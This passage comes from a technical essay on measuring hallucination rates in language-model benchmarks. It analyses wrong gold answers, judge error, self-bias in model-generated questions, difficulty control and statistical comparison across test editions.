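Almost all of these reviewers compared the gold answer only with its source. The HalluLens instructions were to judge answers solely by the reference text. If Wikipedia gives the wrong year for a battle and the generator copies it, the answer still passes.

News articles have the same problem. Li and colleagues warn that their program may pick up stories that are false or later retracted. An article can also be right but imprecise. The BBC report mentioned earlier rounded the length of the India-Bangladesh border, so the usual, more exact figure counted as wrong.

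How much a mistake in Wikipedia matters depends on the definition of hallucination. By Bang and colleagues' definition, a model that repeats the mistake isn't hallucinating, so grading against the mistaken gold answer gives the right verdict. But if the model learned the correct year from another book or website, its reply also agrees with its training data, and the judge marks it wrong.

To estimate how often sources are wrong, reviewers would have to check each answer against independent references. This takes much longer than reading one passage, which is probably why none of these four teams reports doing it.

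### How wrong gold answers change the rate

Suppose a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong and a model's true hallucination rate per attempt is *h*. On questions with a right gold answer, the judge marks a share *h* of the replies wrong. On questions with a wrong gold answer, it marks every correct reply wrong. If the model's wrong replies never happen to match the wrong gold answers, the judge marks those wrong too. The measured rate is then:

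- measured rate = *h*(1 − *e*) + *e* = *h* + *e*(1 − *h*)

Wrong gold answers cause correct replies to be marked as errors, so they inflate the measured rate most for the best models, which give the most correct replies. If 2.8% of gold answers are wrong, as in HalluLens when all seven doubtful ones are counted as wrong, a true rate of 5% is measured as 7.7%, which is more than 50% too high, while a true rate of 45% is measured as 46.5%. A model that never made a mistake would still have a measured rate of 2.8%.

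Comparisons between models are less affected. Two models with true hallucination rates of 3% and 5% would score 5.7% and 7.7%, so the gap is still two points. But the second model would appear to hallucinate about a third more often than the first, when it actually does so two thirds more often.

The formula can be reversed to estimate the true rate:

- *h* = (measured rate − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

This correction lowers GPT-4o's 45.2% on HalluLens to 43.6%. For a very good model, the result depends heavily on *e*, which the designers know only roughly. The HalluLens sample is consistent with an *e* of 1.4% to 5.7%, so a true rate of 5% could be measured as anything from 6.3% to 10.4%. If all the questions that LiveNewsBench's reviewer rejected had wrong gold answers, a true 5% would be measured as 19%, though some of those questions surely had other faults.

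The assumption that wrong replies never match wrong gold answers is often false. A model may make the same mistake as the generator, and the judge then marks its wrong reply correct. A more general version is:

- measured rate − true rate = *e* × (*c* − *r*)

Here *c* is the share of questions with wrong gold answers that the model answers correctly, and *r* is the share on which it repeats the gold answer's mistake. If *r* is larger than *c*, the model's measured hallucination rate is too low.

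### When the judge is wrong

Even with a perfect set of questions, the judge can misread replies. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result. The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, which needs two figures. Applied to hallucinations, sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the judge marks wrong, and specificity is the share of correct replies that it marks correct. Then:

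- true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Bang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their judge, which was 95.56% for correctness. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong replies, sensitivity and specificity are both 95.56%, and the correction lowers GPT-4o's rate from 45.2% to 44.7% and Llama-3.1-405B's from 26.8% to 24.6%. As with wrong gold answers, the effect is largest for the best models:

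| True rate | With 2.8% wrong gold answers | With judge errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 45% | 46.5% | 46.8% |

A judge that is equally likely to misgrade a hallucinated answer and a correct one pulls the measured hallucination rate towards 50%. This barely changes a rate already near 50%, but it can make a model with a true rate of 5% appear to hallucinate more than twice as often as it does.

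Bang and colleagues don't say how many replies they checked to measure the judge's accuracy. Their figures would fit a sample of 90, with three errors in judging abstention and four in judging correctness. If the sample was that small, the judge's error rate for correctness could be between about 2% and 11%.

The judge makes more errors with long answers. For LongWiki, the HalluLens task with paragraph-length replies, reviewers checked 500 claims and agreed with the program's verdict on 76.8%. For 15.4% of the claims, the program missed relevant evidence in Wikipedia. Sometimes the judge reached the right verdict anyway, perhaps from its own knowledge, as with the claim that human hair is made of keratin. The program marked 29% of GPT-4o's claims as unsupported, but this is a rough estimate because reviewers disagreed with nearly a quarter of the verdicts they checked.

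#### Abstentions counted as answers

The HalluLens judge recognised abstentions with an accuracy of 96.67%. Its errors can still greatly distort the measured hallucination rate of a model that abstains often. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83.1% of the questions, according to the judge, and attempted the other 16.9%. If the judge mistakes 3.33% of abstentions for attempts and 3.33% of attempts for abstentions, then 2.8 of those 16.9 points are really abstentions. The judge would probably mark them all wrong, because replies like "I don't have information about that" can hardly match a gold answer. Without them, the model's hallucination rate per attempt would fall from 48.4% to about 38%.

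The same error would hardly change the rate per attempt for GPT-4o, which rarely abstains. A judge that is equally accurate for both models could therefore still distort the comparison between them.

This is only an illustration, because the errors can't be equally common in both directions for every model. The judge counted 1.05% of Mistral-Nemo's replies as abstentions, but that share would be at least 3.33% if the judge mistook 3.33% of real answers for abstentions.

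#### Why overall agreement isn't enough

KGHaluBench first compares a similarity score with a threshold to decide whether a reply describes the right entity. Robertson and colleagues had nine postgraduate students judge 495 replies for this entity check and 405 items for the later fact check. The students agreed with the entity check in 79.19% of cases and with the fact check in 87.74%.

The published precision and recall imply that, according to the students, 205 of the 495 replies described the right entity and 290 did not. From this, the sensitivity and specificity follow for each of the three thresholds that the team tried:

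| Threshold | Agreement with people | Wrong-entity replies caught (sensitivity) | Right-entity replies accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 79.2% | 83.4% | 73.2% |
| 0.725 | 79.0% | 74.8% | 84.9% |
| 0.700 | 78.0% | 66.2% | 94.6% |

The agreement is almost the same in each row, but the errors are very different. The check rejects more than a quarter of the good replies at the highest threshold and accepts a third of the bad ones at the lowest. Robertson and colleagues would rather accept bad replies than reject good ones, since a reply about the wrong entity should do poorly in the fact check anyway. However, their main reported result, 79.19%, comes from the highest threshold.

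GPT-5's breadth rate, the share of its attempts that failed the entity check, was 8.2%. If the students' results applied to GPT-5, the check would reject at least 15% of even a perfect model's replies at the two higher thresholds, so a rate of 8.2% would be impossible. At a threshold of 0.700, the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers GPT-5's rate to 4.7%.

For Gemma-2-9B, the same correction raises the rate from 60.2% to 90.1%. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that most replies that passed the check were about the wrong entity, yet those replies got nearly half the requested facts right. More likely, the check makes different kinds of errors with different models, and the figures from a mixed sample don't fit Gemma. A reliable correction would need a separate human check for each model, or at least one for strong models and another for weak ones.

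Robertson and colleagues don't break down the fact check's 87.74% figure by type of error, so readers can't properly correct the depth rates. If the errors were equally common in both directions, correction would lower GPT-5's depth rate from 23.9% to about 15%.

### Models that answer their own questions

Many teams test the model that wrote the questions alongside other models. In HalluLens, Llama-3.1-70B wrote the questions and gold answers, graded the replies and was one of the thirteen models tested. A model might do unusually well on its own questions because they cover facts it can recall, because their wording suits it, or because it repeats mistakes it made in the gold answers.

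Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this advantage, which they call self-bias. Seven models each generated a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven then took every test. Since some tests were harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of the group. They did the same for two tests written by people, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias is the difference:

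- self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average score is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. They had each model reword human-written questions, which isolates the effect of style. They also combined human-written questions with the model's own answers, which isolates the effect of wrong gold answers. To test the choice of questions, they kept the model's questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them, as a substitute for human experts. Wrong gold answers had by far the largest effect:

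| Cause | Share in mathematics | Share in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answers | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Style | 15% | 9% |

Some models did worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that these models had seen questions from MATH or MMLU-Pro in training, which inflated their baseline scores on the human-written tests. The measured self-bias is therefore probably too low for these models.

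#### How far this applies to hallucination tests

Neither test measures hallucination, and the main cause should be much weaker in a test like HalluLens. A model that writes a mathematics problem has to solve it to produce the gold answer, and it may well repeat any mistake when it takes the test. The HalluLens generator only has to copy a name or date from a passage, and it seems to get at most about 3% wrong.

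The earlier formula gives the maximum effect. With 2.8% wrong gold answers, a model that repeated all of the generator's mistakes would gain 2.8 points, and a model that answered all those questions correctly would lose 2.8. This 5.6-point difference is too small to explain why GPT-4o's rate per attempt was 18 points higher than Llama-3.1-405B's, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

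The choice of questions has no such limit. A section of a Wikipedia page may contain fifty facts, and the generator picks one. If it tends to pick facts it learned in training, related models may have learned them too. Nobody seems to have measured this for HalluLens. In OKBench, GPT-4.1 generated the questions, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored highest when models answered without the articles. This could be because the two models are related or because GPT-4o had learned more than the other models tested, and the results don't show which.

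#### Using several generators

Yuan and colleagues propose having several models write the test together. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and see each other's answers before choosing a gold answer. A program then combines their questions into one test, taking more from some models than from others.

To decide how many questions to take from each generator, the program starts with equal shares and calculates how all the models score on the combined test. It then gives a larger share to generators whose own tests produce scores similar to the combined ones, recalculates, and continues until the shares stop changing. This assumes that a generator with a strong bias will produce scores that disagree with the other generators' scores.

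Yuan and colleagues report that self-bias fell to almost zero. Across three tasks, seven generators and two ways of writing questions, the average correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The human-written tests are an imperfect standard, however, because the team's results suggest that some of the models had trained on them. The method also relies on the generators having different biases. If most of them make the same mistake, the combined test will contain it too, and the program will take fewer questions from the one that got it right.

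A simpler remedy is to use several generators and leave out each model's own questions when scoring it. This removes most of the direct advantage without weighting, although closely related models may still benefit from each other's questions. Each model's score then comes from a somewhat different set of questions, so comparisons are fair only if the generators write equally hard questions.

Tests that use passages can reduce the problem further by having a different model extract the gold answer. LiveNewsBench found that a weaker model sometimes disagrees because it has misread the passage. A person could keep the hard questions without reading the whole set by reviewing only the questions on which the two models disagree.

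## Keeping difficulty under control

A new set of questions can change a model's hallucination rate even when the model is the same, because some facts are harder than others. Suppose a model never abstains and gets wrong 10% of questions about well-known facts and 70% of questions about obscure ones. On a set with equal numbers of both, its hallucination rate is 40%. If the next set contains 60% obscure questions, the rate rises to 46%.

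Large sets reduce this problem. If a program draws questions at random from an evenly mixed pool, the standard deviation of this model's rate is about 4 points with 150 questions and 0.7 with 5,000. Fixing the mix at half and half lowers these figures to 3.2 and 0.5 points. Some variation remains because questions of the same kind also differ from each other.

Adding questions doesn't correct a systematic shift in difficulty, such as one caused by a new generator that produces more questions about obscure details. Such a shift can also change which model has the lower error rate. If model A gets 5% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones wrong, and model B gets 15% and 45% wrong, B has the lower error rate on an even mix (30% against 32.5%), but A has the lower rate when 80% of the questions are easy (16% against 21%).

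In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat every test score as an average over the difficulties of its questions. They took 25 tests in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and compared the difficulties of each test's questions to an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of the tests, the difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range to match that spread.

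They also prove a limit on how much a mismatch in difficulty can distort the gap between two models. If the gap changes by at most half a point for every 1% of the difficulty range, a 10% mismatch can distort it by at most 5 points. Two models further apart than that on the intended mix will keep their order. An even spread of difficulty is only a default for designers who have no better target. For a hallucination test, the obvious target is the mix of facts users ask about, but designers rarely know it.

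### Fixing the mix before writing questions

HalluLens controls the mix by sorting Wikipedia pages according to their harmonic centrality, which measures how easily a reader can reach a page by following links:

- harmonic centrality of a page = the sum, over all other pages, of 1 ÷ (the smallest number of clicks from that page to this one)

A page scores 3 + 10 × ½ = 8 if three other pages link to it directly and ten more lead to it in two clicks. Pages with no route to it add nothing. Bang and colleagues use this score as a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training data. World War II and the band Maroon 5 are well-known topics, while *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar, is an obscure one. The scores define the ten difficulty levels, or bins, which run from 0 (hardest) to 9 (easiest) and are sampled equally.

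All thirteen models answered more questions correctly in the easier bins. The Llama and Claude models abstained most often in the hardest bin, while GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo rarely abstained in any bin. The hallucination rate per attempt was generally lower on easier questions, but for Llama-3.1-405B it stayed roughly the same across bins.

If Llama gets 27% of its attempts wrong whatever the difficulty, its rate of wrong answers per question falls from 13.5% when it abstains on half the questions to 8.1% when it abstains on 70%. A harder set could therefore make Llama look better by this measure, while GPT-4o would look worse. An uncontrolled mix of difficulties can bias the rate in either direction, depending on how a model abstains.

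Bang and colleagues introduced the bins to keep results stable from one set to the next, and the results were stable. Over three runs, the standard deviation averaged 0.64 points for abstentions, 1.01 for the rate per attempt and 0.56 for the share of correct answers. However, 5,000 independent random questions without bins would give about 0.58 points for the share of correct answers, averaged over the same models, so the size of the set seems to explain most of the stability. The bins are probably more useful as protection against a systematic shift, such as replacing the 2023 collection of pages with one that contains more obscure topics.

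#### What a page's popularity misses

Centrality describes a whole page, but each question is about one fact. The page on Maroon 5 may mention a session musician whom hardly anyone has written about. Conversely, a model could work out where *Nesomys narindaensis* lived without having read its page, because all known species of *Nesomys* live in Madagascar. HalluLens picks a section at random and lets the generator choose the fact, so the bins don't control how obscure the fact is or whether a model can infer it.

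The type of answer also affects difficulty. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that on Japanese quiz questions, models had more trouble than people with numerical answers and with answers that have no Wikipedia entry. Two HalluLens sets with identical bins could therefore differ in difficulty because one asks for more dates and quantities. A designer could also fix the share of each answer type.

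Human ratings of difficulty only partly predict how hard questions are for models. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a French trivia test in which models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. But on the topics where models did worst, they scored close to random guessing at every level, while five French speakers did steadily worse as the level rose. Even easy questions are apparently hard for a model trained on little text about the topic. This supports using a measure of how well known the topic is instead, even if it can't distinguish between facts on the same page.

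Obscure topics do not always produce the most hallucinations. In another HalluLens task, Bang and colleagues asked models about invented businesses and events in real cities and countries. Models most often described these as real when the place was moderately well known. Bang and colleagues suggest that models can detect that they lack information about an obscure place, and have enough information about a famous one to detect the invention.

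### Adjusting the score afterwards

KGHaluBench draws its entities at random and estimates the difficulty of the resulting questions so it can adjust a model's score for an unusually easy or hard set. The estimate combines how popular the entity is with how hard the requested facts are to recall.

For popularity, Robertson and colleagues use seven figures for each entity:

- views of its page from 2017 to 2025
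- links to it from other sites
- neighbours in the knowledge graph
- identifiers in external databases
- length of its Wikipedia page
- statements about it in Wikidata
- references that support those statements

To decide how much each figure should count, they ran 34 models on 1,500 questions each and trained a program on 70% of the results to predict how well models know an entity. They also give each type of entity a weight, because models tend to know more about fictional characters, say, than about paintings. Each relation has a weight too, and the average of the three relation weights is the question's complexity. The difficulty is then:

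- difficulty = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (complexity − popularity)))

Complexity and popularity both range from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply difficulty rises. When complexity and popularity are equal, the difficulty is 0.5. With α = 5, a complexity of 0.7 and a popularity of 0.3 give a difficulty of 0.88, and swapping those values gives 0.12.

#### Relation weights that seem to run backwards

The formula works only if relations that models find hard get high weights, but the method Robertson and colleagues describe gives them low weights. They average the scores that models earned on questions with each relation, then rescale the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Models usually know an album's artist better than its record label, so "artist" would probably get the higher weight, and the formula would treat a question about the artist as harder than one about the label.

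The weights for entity types also come from average scores, but they work in the right direction because they add to popularity, which the formula subtracts. Perhaps the team's code reverses the relation weights and the paper omits that step. In the appendix, the rank correlation between estimated difficulty and score was −0.40 on the 30% of results held back from training, so models did worse on questions rated as harder. This is only a partial check, because popularity alone could produce that result even if the relation weights ran backwards.

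If a reply fails the entity check, the program estimates difficulty from the average weight for that type of entity and ignores the three requested relations. The same question can therefore count as harder for one model than for another.

#### Weighted accuracy

KGHaluBench applies the adjustment to accuracy, the share of available points that a model earns:

- weighted accuracy = accuracy × (difficulty of this set ÷ average difficulty of all sets)

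If a set is 10% harder than average, the formula raises an accuracy of 60% to 66%, which looks reasonable, but it raises 95% to 104.5%, which is impossible. This is not yet a practical problem, because the best model in the published results, GPT-5, had a weighted accuracy of 65.6%. However, the formula adds the most points to the scores of models with the least room for improvement.

Adjusting the odds of a correct answer would avoid this. Raising 60% to 66% multiplies the odds by about 1.29 (from 60:40 to 66:34). Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise 95% to 96.1%, and no score could pass 100%.

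The adjustment also makes little difference. Averaged over the 25 models, the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.57 points to 2.45. Robertson and colleagues see this as evidence of a fairer and more stable test, but asking 165 questions per run instead of 150 should reduce the variation by about as much. The adjustment covers only accuracy, so the breadth and depth rates, which are the benchmark's actual hallucination rates, are not corrected for difficulty.

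### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Popularity is only a guess at difficulty. A more direct method is to see which models can answer each question, but the share of models that fail is misleading by itself. A question that five weak models miss may be much easier than one that five strong models miss. Item response theory, which exam boards have used for decades, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

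- probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A program estimates abilities and difficulties by looking for the values that best explain a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

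The Rasch model also shows why matching the average difficulty of two sets isn't enough. A language model with an ability of 2 will get about 12% wrong on a set in which every question has a difficulty of 0, but about 26% wrong on a set with the same average in which half the questions are at −2 and half at +2. KGHaluBench's weighted accuracy uses only a set's average difficulty, so it can't correct for differences in spread.

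More elaborate versions describe each question with additional numbers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present a system called ATLAS that uses three:

- probability of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models, and *c* is the chance that a very weak model gets it right, for instance by guessing. ATLAS estimated these numbers for five public tests, including TruthfulQA, from the answers of more than 3,000 models.

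All of these formulas allow only two outcomes, correct and not correct, but a hallucination test has three: a correct answer, a hallucination and an abstention. If a designer counts abstentions as failures, a question that every model declines to answer looks extremely difficult even though it causes no hallucinations. Leaving abstentions out avoids this, but then the estimate depends on the models that answered, which may be the most accurate ones on that topic. To get comparable hallucination rates, a designer would have to estimate each question's abstention rate and hallucination rate separately.

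#### New questions have no track record

A new question has no difficulty estimate because no model has answered it. Exam boards solve this by including new questions in real exams without scoring them, a practice that *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. Test designers can have a panel of models answer the questions before the evaluation, but that takes time and computing power. Sun and colleagues collected up to 32 answers per question from each of 12 models. Doing the same for a HalluLens set of 5,000 questions would take up to 1.9 million answers, while writing the set takes about 10,000 model calls.

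Fewer answers give rougher estimates. With one answer from each of 12 models, a question's estimated difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.58 units. An error of that size can make a 50% chance of success look like 64%.

A trial also exposes the questions to the companies whose models the test is meant to evaluate, because the questions pass through those companies' servers unless the designer runs every panel model on private computers. It also takes time, so questions about the day's news are not quite as current when the test is used.

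### Predicting difficulty from the text

Designers could avoid these costs if a program could predict a question's difficulty from its wording. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains such a predictor on questions whose difficulty is already known. It also trains a generator to write new questions at a requested difficulty. Checking the generated questions with the predictor brought their difficulty much closer to the target. However, the paper warns that a poor predictor can lead to questions that are easier or harder than intended, and recommends that experts check them.

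Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested how far predictions carry over to other kinds of questions. They used 11 groups of questions from existing tests, including one called "wikifact". A small language model turned each question into a vector that represents its meaning. For each group, their program learned from 80% of the questions and predicted which of the rest each tested model would answer correctly.

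Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program's score is the probability that it rated the first as easier for that model. Random guessing would score 50%. Predictions worked well within a group, but when the program trained on one group and predicted another, most scores were much closer to 50%. Even these scores may overstate the program's success, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile, so the program did no better than the reported figure for nine models in ten.

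A predictor trained on last quarter's questions might therefore work for a new edition with the same source and format. Relying on it after a switch from encyclopaedia pages to news would be risky, although that is when a designer would most need it.

In education, too, attempts to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions from their text have had limited success, and better ways of representing the text may not help much, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). The paper instead has language models rate or answer the questions, and uses their uncertainty between the options to help estimate difficulty. That may produce better estimates, but models would again have to see the questions before the test.

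Asking a generator for hard questions does not reliably produce them. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) had GPT-4o mini write questions at ten levels of difficulty and compared them with three well-known tests, including MATH and MMLU-Pro. The generator controlled difficulty less well than the people who made those tests, and its hardest questions were easier than theirs.

### Selecting questions by difficulty

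A panel of models answers the questions in FactQA, the refreshed set on the aiXamine platform, in advance. The selection criteria include difficulty and separation (how well a question tells the models apart).

Selecting questions this way makes a test more efficient, because a question that every model gets right doesn't help rank them. But it changes the meaning of the hallucination rate. Suppose a model is tested on 2,000 candidate questions, half of them easy and half hard, and gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 22.5%. If the program keeps 300 easy and 700 hard questions, the rate rises to 29.5%. The first figure estimates how often the model is wrong about the kind of facts that the generator picks from Wikipedia, while the second also depends on the selection rule.

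Selecting questions that separate models removes those that all models get right or all get wrong. Removing questions that all models get wrong is useful when the gold answer is faulty, since every model then appears to fail. However, it also removes questions that expose false beliefs shared by all the models. Users may be least likely to notice these hallucinations, because asking a second chatbot would confirm them.

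The outcome also depends on which models are on the panel. If designers replace old panel models with better ones and keep looking for questions that about half the panel misses, the questions will get harder. The measured hallucination rate could then stay level for years even as models become more reliable.

The panel models may also be at a disadvantage. Some questions look hard only because the panel happened to miss them, and selecting those questions lowers the panel's scores relative to those of other models. To avoid this, a designer could select questions using one group of models and test another.

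ATLAS selects questions efficiently without changing the meaning of the score. It picks the most informative questions for each model, estimates the model's ability from its answers, and then calculates the model's expected accuracy on the whole test. It needed only 30 to 89 questions per test, and the calculated accuracies closely matched the real ones. But the method requires a difficulty estimate for every question in the pool, which a newly generated set doesn't have.

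### Whether model-written questions are easier

Even when the mix of topics stays the same, difficulty can depend on who or what writes the questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written tests, CondaQA and DROP. In both, the model being tested reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. CondaQA tests whether the model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can reason about quantities. GPT-4-Turbo worked from passages in the original tests, and the researchers improved its instructions over many rounds.

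Five models, all since superseded, then took both versions. The CondaQA scores are the share of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure how closely the words of each reply match the gold answer:

| Model | CondaQA, by people | CondaQA, by GPT-4-Turbo | DROP, by people | DROP, by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
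| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The CondaQA scores on human-written questions are consistent with a sample of 116 questions, so some of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

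The one clear exception was CondaQA's additional check of whether a model can answer the same question correctly for four slightly different versions of a passage. Llama-3.3-70B did this for 51.2% of the human-written groups but only 36.4% of the generated ones.

Gill and colleagues think the generated questions are easier because they follow the instructions closely and lack the variety of human writing. The human-written CondaQA questions also tended to be much longer. When 16 language-technology researchers compared the two without knowing which was which, they often preferred the generated ones. A reviewer who checks only whether questions follow the rules may well miss that they have become too easy.

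Some of the difference may be due to question quality, though. The researchers kept a generated question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two out of three people agreed on the answer. They considered only 58% of the original CondaQA questions and 78% of the DROP questions valid. If the human-written sets contained more ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers, the models would have scored lower on them without the questions being any harder.

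These results also come from tests that supply the passage, so the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Without a passage, the difficulty of a hallucination test depends mostly on which facts are chosen. A generator that picks the most prominent fact in a section will produce an easy test, while HalluLens's random sections and obscure pages make for a hard one. A designer who switches generators can't assume that the difficulty will stay the same, though nothing suggests that model-written questions must be easy. With an open-weight generator, such as the Llama-3.1-70B that HalluLens uses, at least no company can withdraw the model between question sets.

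## Comparing hallucination rates between editions

If a model gets 45% of the questions wrong on one edition of a test and 43% on the next, the model may have improved, or the new questions may be easier. The difference may also be due to chance, because each edition is a sample of the questions that the generator could have produced.

### How much chance can move a rate

For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the typical size of the chance error is the standard error:

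- standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the rate that an unlimited supply of questions would give. For a rate of 45%:

| Questions per edition | Standard error | 95% range for one rate | Gap between two editions that chance often produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.1 points | ± 8.0 points | up to 11 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 points | up to 4.4 points |
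| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ± 1.4 points | up to 2.0 points |

The values in the last column are larger because both editions contribute error. A run of KGHaluBench has 150 questions, so a rate near 45% could easily move by ten points from one run to the next. Robertson and colleagues ran each model ten times, for a total of 1,500 questions, which reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points.

Hallucination rates per attempt exclude the questions a model declines, so they are based on fewer questions. In HalluLens, Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the 5,000 questions, which left about 845 attempts and a standard error of 1.7 points. GPT-4o attempted nearly 4,800, for a standard error of 0.7 points.

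Bang and colleagues report that the HalluLens rate per attempt had an average standard deviation of about one point over three runs. They wanted low variance between different versions of the test set, so each run presumably used newly generated questions. The reported figure is consistent with this, since the formula predicts an average of about 0.9 points over the thirteen models with 5,000 new questions per run. If the runs had reused the same questions, only randomness in the replies and the grading would have changed the rates, and the variation would probably have been smaller.

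The three runs apparently used the same 2023 collection of pages, the same generator and the same judge, so rates can be expected to vary by one point when only the questions change. A new generator or judge could add much more variation.

### Testing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because the difference between their rates then depends only on the questions that one model gets wrong and the other doesn't.

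Suppose an old model and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions, and the old one gets 450 wrong while the new one gets 420 wrong. Both fail on 360, only the old model fails on 90, and only the new model on 60. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.2, so it is unlikely to be chance. If each model had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and the same difference could easily have been chance. To match the precision of the shared set, each model would have needed about 3,300 questions.

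Rates per attempt are harder to pair because the models may attempt different questions. Comparing only the questions that both attempted would leave out most of the hard ones if either model tends to abstain on them. A designer can instead draw thousands of random samples from the question set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both rates for each sample. If both models' replies to a question are always sampled together, the spread of the differences between the two rates gives the standard error.

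A clear difference in the average can still depend on a few topics. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, none of them specifically about hallucination. For each pair, Oh checked whether the gap was large compared with the variation between tasks, whether the better model won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would still lead without a fifth of them. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. On one test with 57 subjects, the comparisons among the top ten models were the most fragile.

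Refreshed sets make this problem worse because the next edition may have a different mix of topics. A model that leads only because it is good at sports questions could fall behind if the new edition has fewer of them.

#### Questions from the same document

The standard error formula assumes that a model's result on one question gives no hint about its result on another. Questions about the same article often break this assumption. A model that has never heard of a court case will probably miss several questions about it, so five questions on the case provide less information than five on separate subjects. A common approximation is:

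- effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *m* is the number of questions per article, and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same article. Li and colleagues prompted for five questions per article in OKBench, so the 2,350 questions in the March 2025 set came from about 470 articles. If *r* is 0.3, the set is equivalent to about 1,070 independent questions. If a model always gets either all five questions from an article right or all five wrong, the set is equivalent to 470.

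Even that may be too optimistic, because several outlets often cover the same story. Two of OKBench's five published sample questions are about Pope Francis. HalluLens largely avoids the problem by writing one question for each of 5,000 pages.

Ignoring these correlations can affect the ranking of models as well as the margin of error. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, cite work by Siska and colleagues in which accounting for correlated test prompts changed the ranking. When a designer resamples the questions to estimate the standard error, the safest method is to draw whole articles or whole news stories instead of single questions.

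### Keeping a record of each edition

Testing a new model on an old edition requires the original questions, so the designer has to archive them, along with the gold answers and preferably the models' replies.

Li and colleagues adapted the signatures of OKBench's editions from SacreBLEU, a tool for reporting machine-translation scores. Each signature records four things:

- the name and version of the generator, such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14"
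- the settings that control how random its output is
- the date and time of generation
- a random string of characters that identifies the edition

They ask users to cite the full signature and share the questions with their results. They also release the news articles they collect each day so that others can generate new questions from them.

The signature identifies an edition but doesn't prove that a copy is intact. Because the string is random, it stays the same if somebody corrects a gold answer or loses half the file. A string calculated from the questions would change with any edit. A designer could also publish this string on the first day and keep the questions private until retiring the edition. Anyone could then use the string to verify that the questions are the original ones.

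The listed items also omit the prompt and the judge. The judge matters little for OKBench, whose main format is multiple choice, but it would matter for HalluLens. A signature also cannot restore a generator that its developer has changed or withdrawn. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to check their generator regularly.

#### When the judge changes

A new generator can change the difficulty of the questions, as happened when Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite two human-written tests. A new judge can change the results even if the questions and replies stay the same.

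Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared rankings of ten models that summarised news articles and other texts. People marked the hallucinations in the summaries of 75 articles, and the team counted how many of the 45 pairs of models each automatic method ordered differently from the human annotations. FaithJudge, a language model that is given human-marked examples for the same article before it grades a summary, reversed 6 pairs. A public leaderboard that used a small specialised model called HHEM as its judge reversed 16.

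The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the judge. The leaderboard covers many more articles than those 75, which the researchers selected because automatic detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed about them. Still, switching the leaderboard from one judge to the other could reorder many of its models even if none of them had changed.

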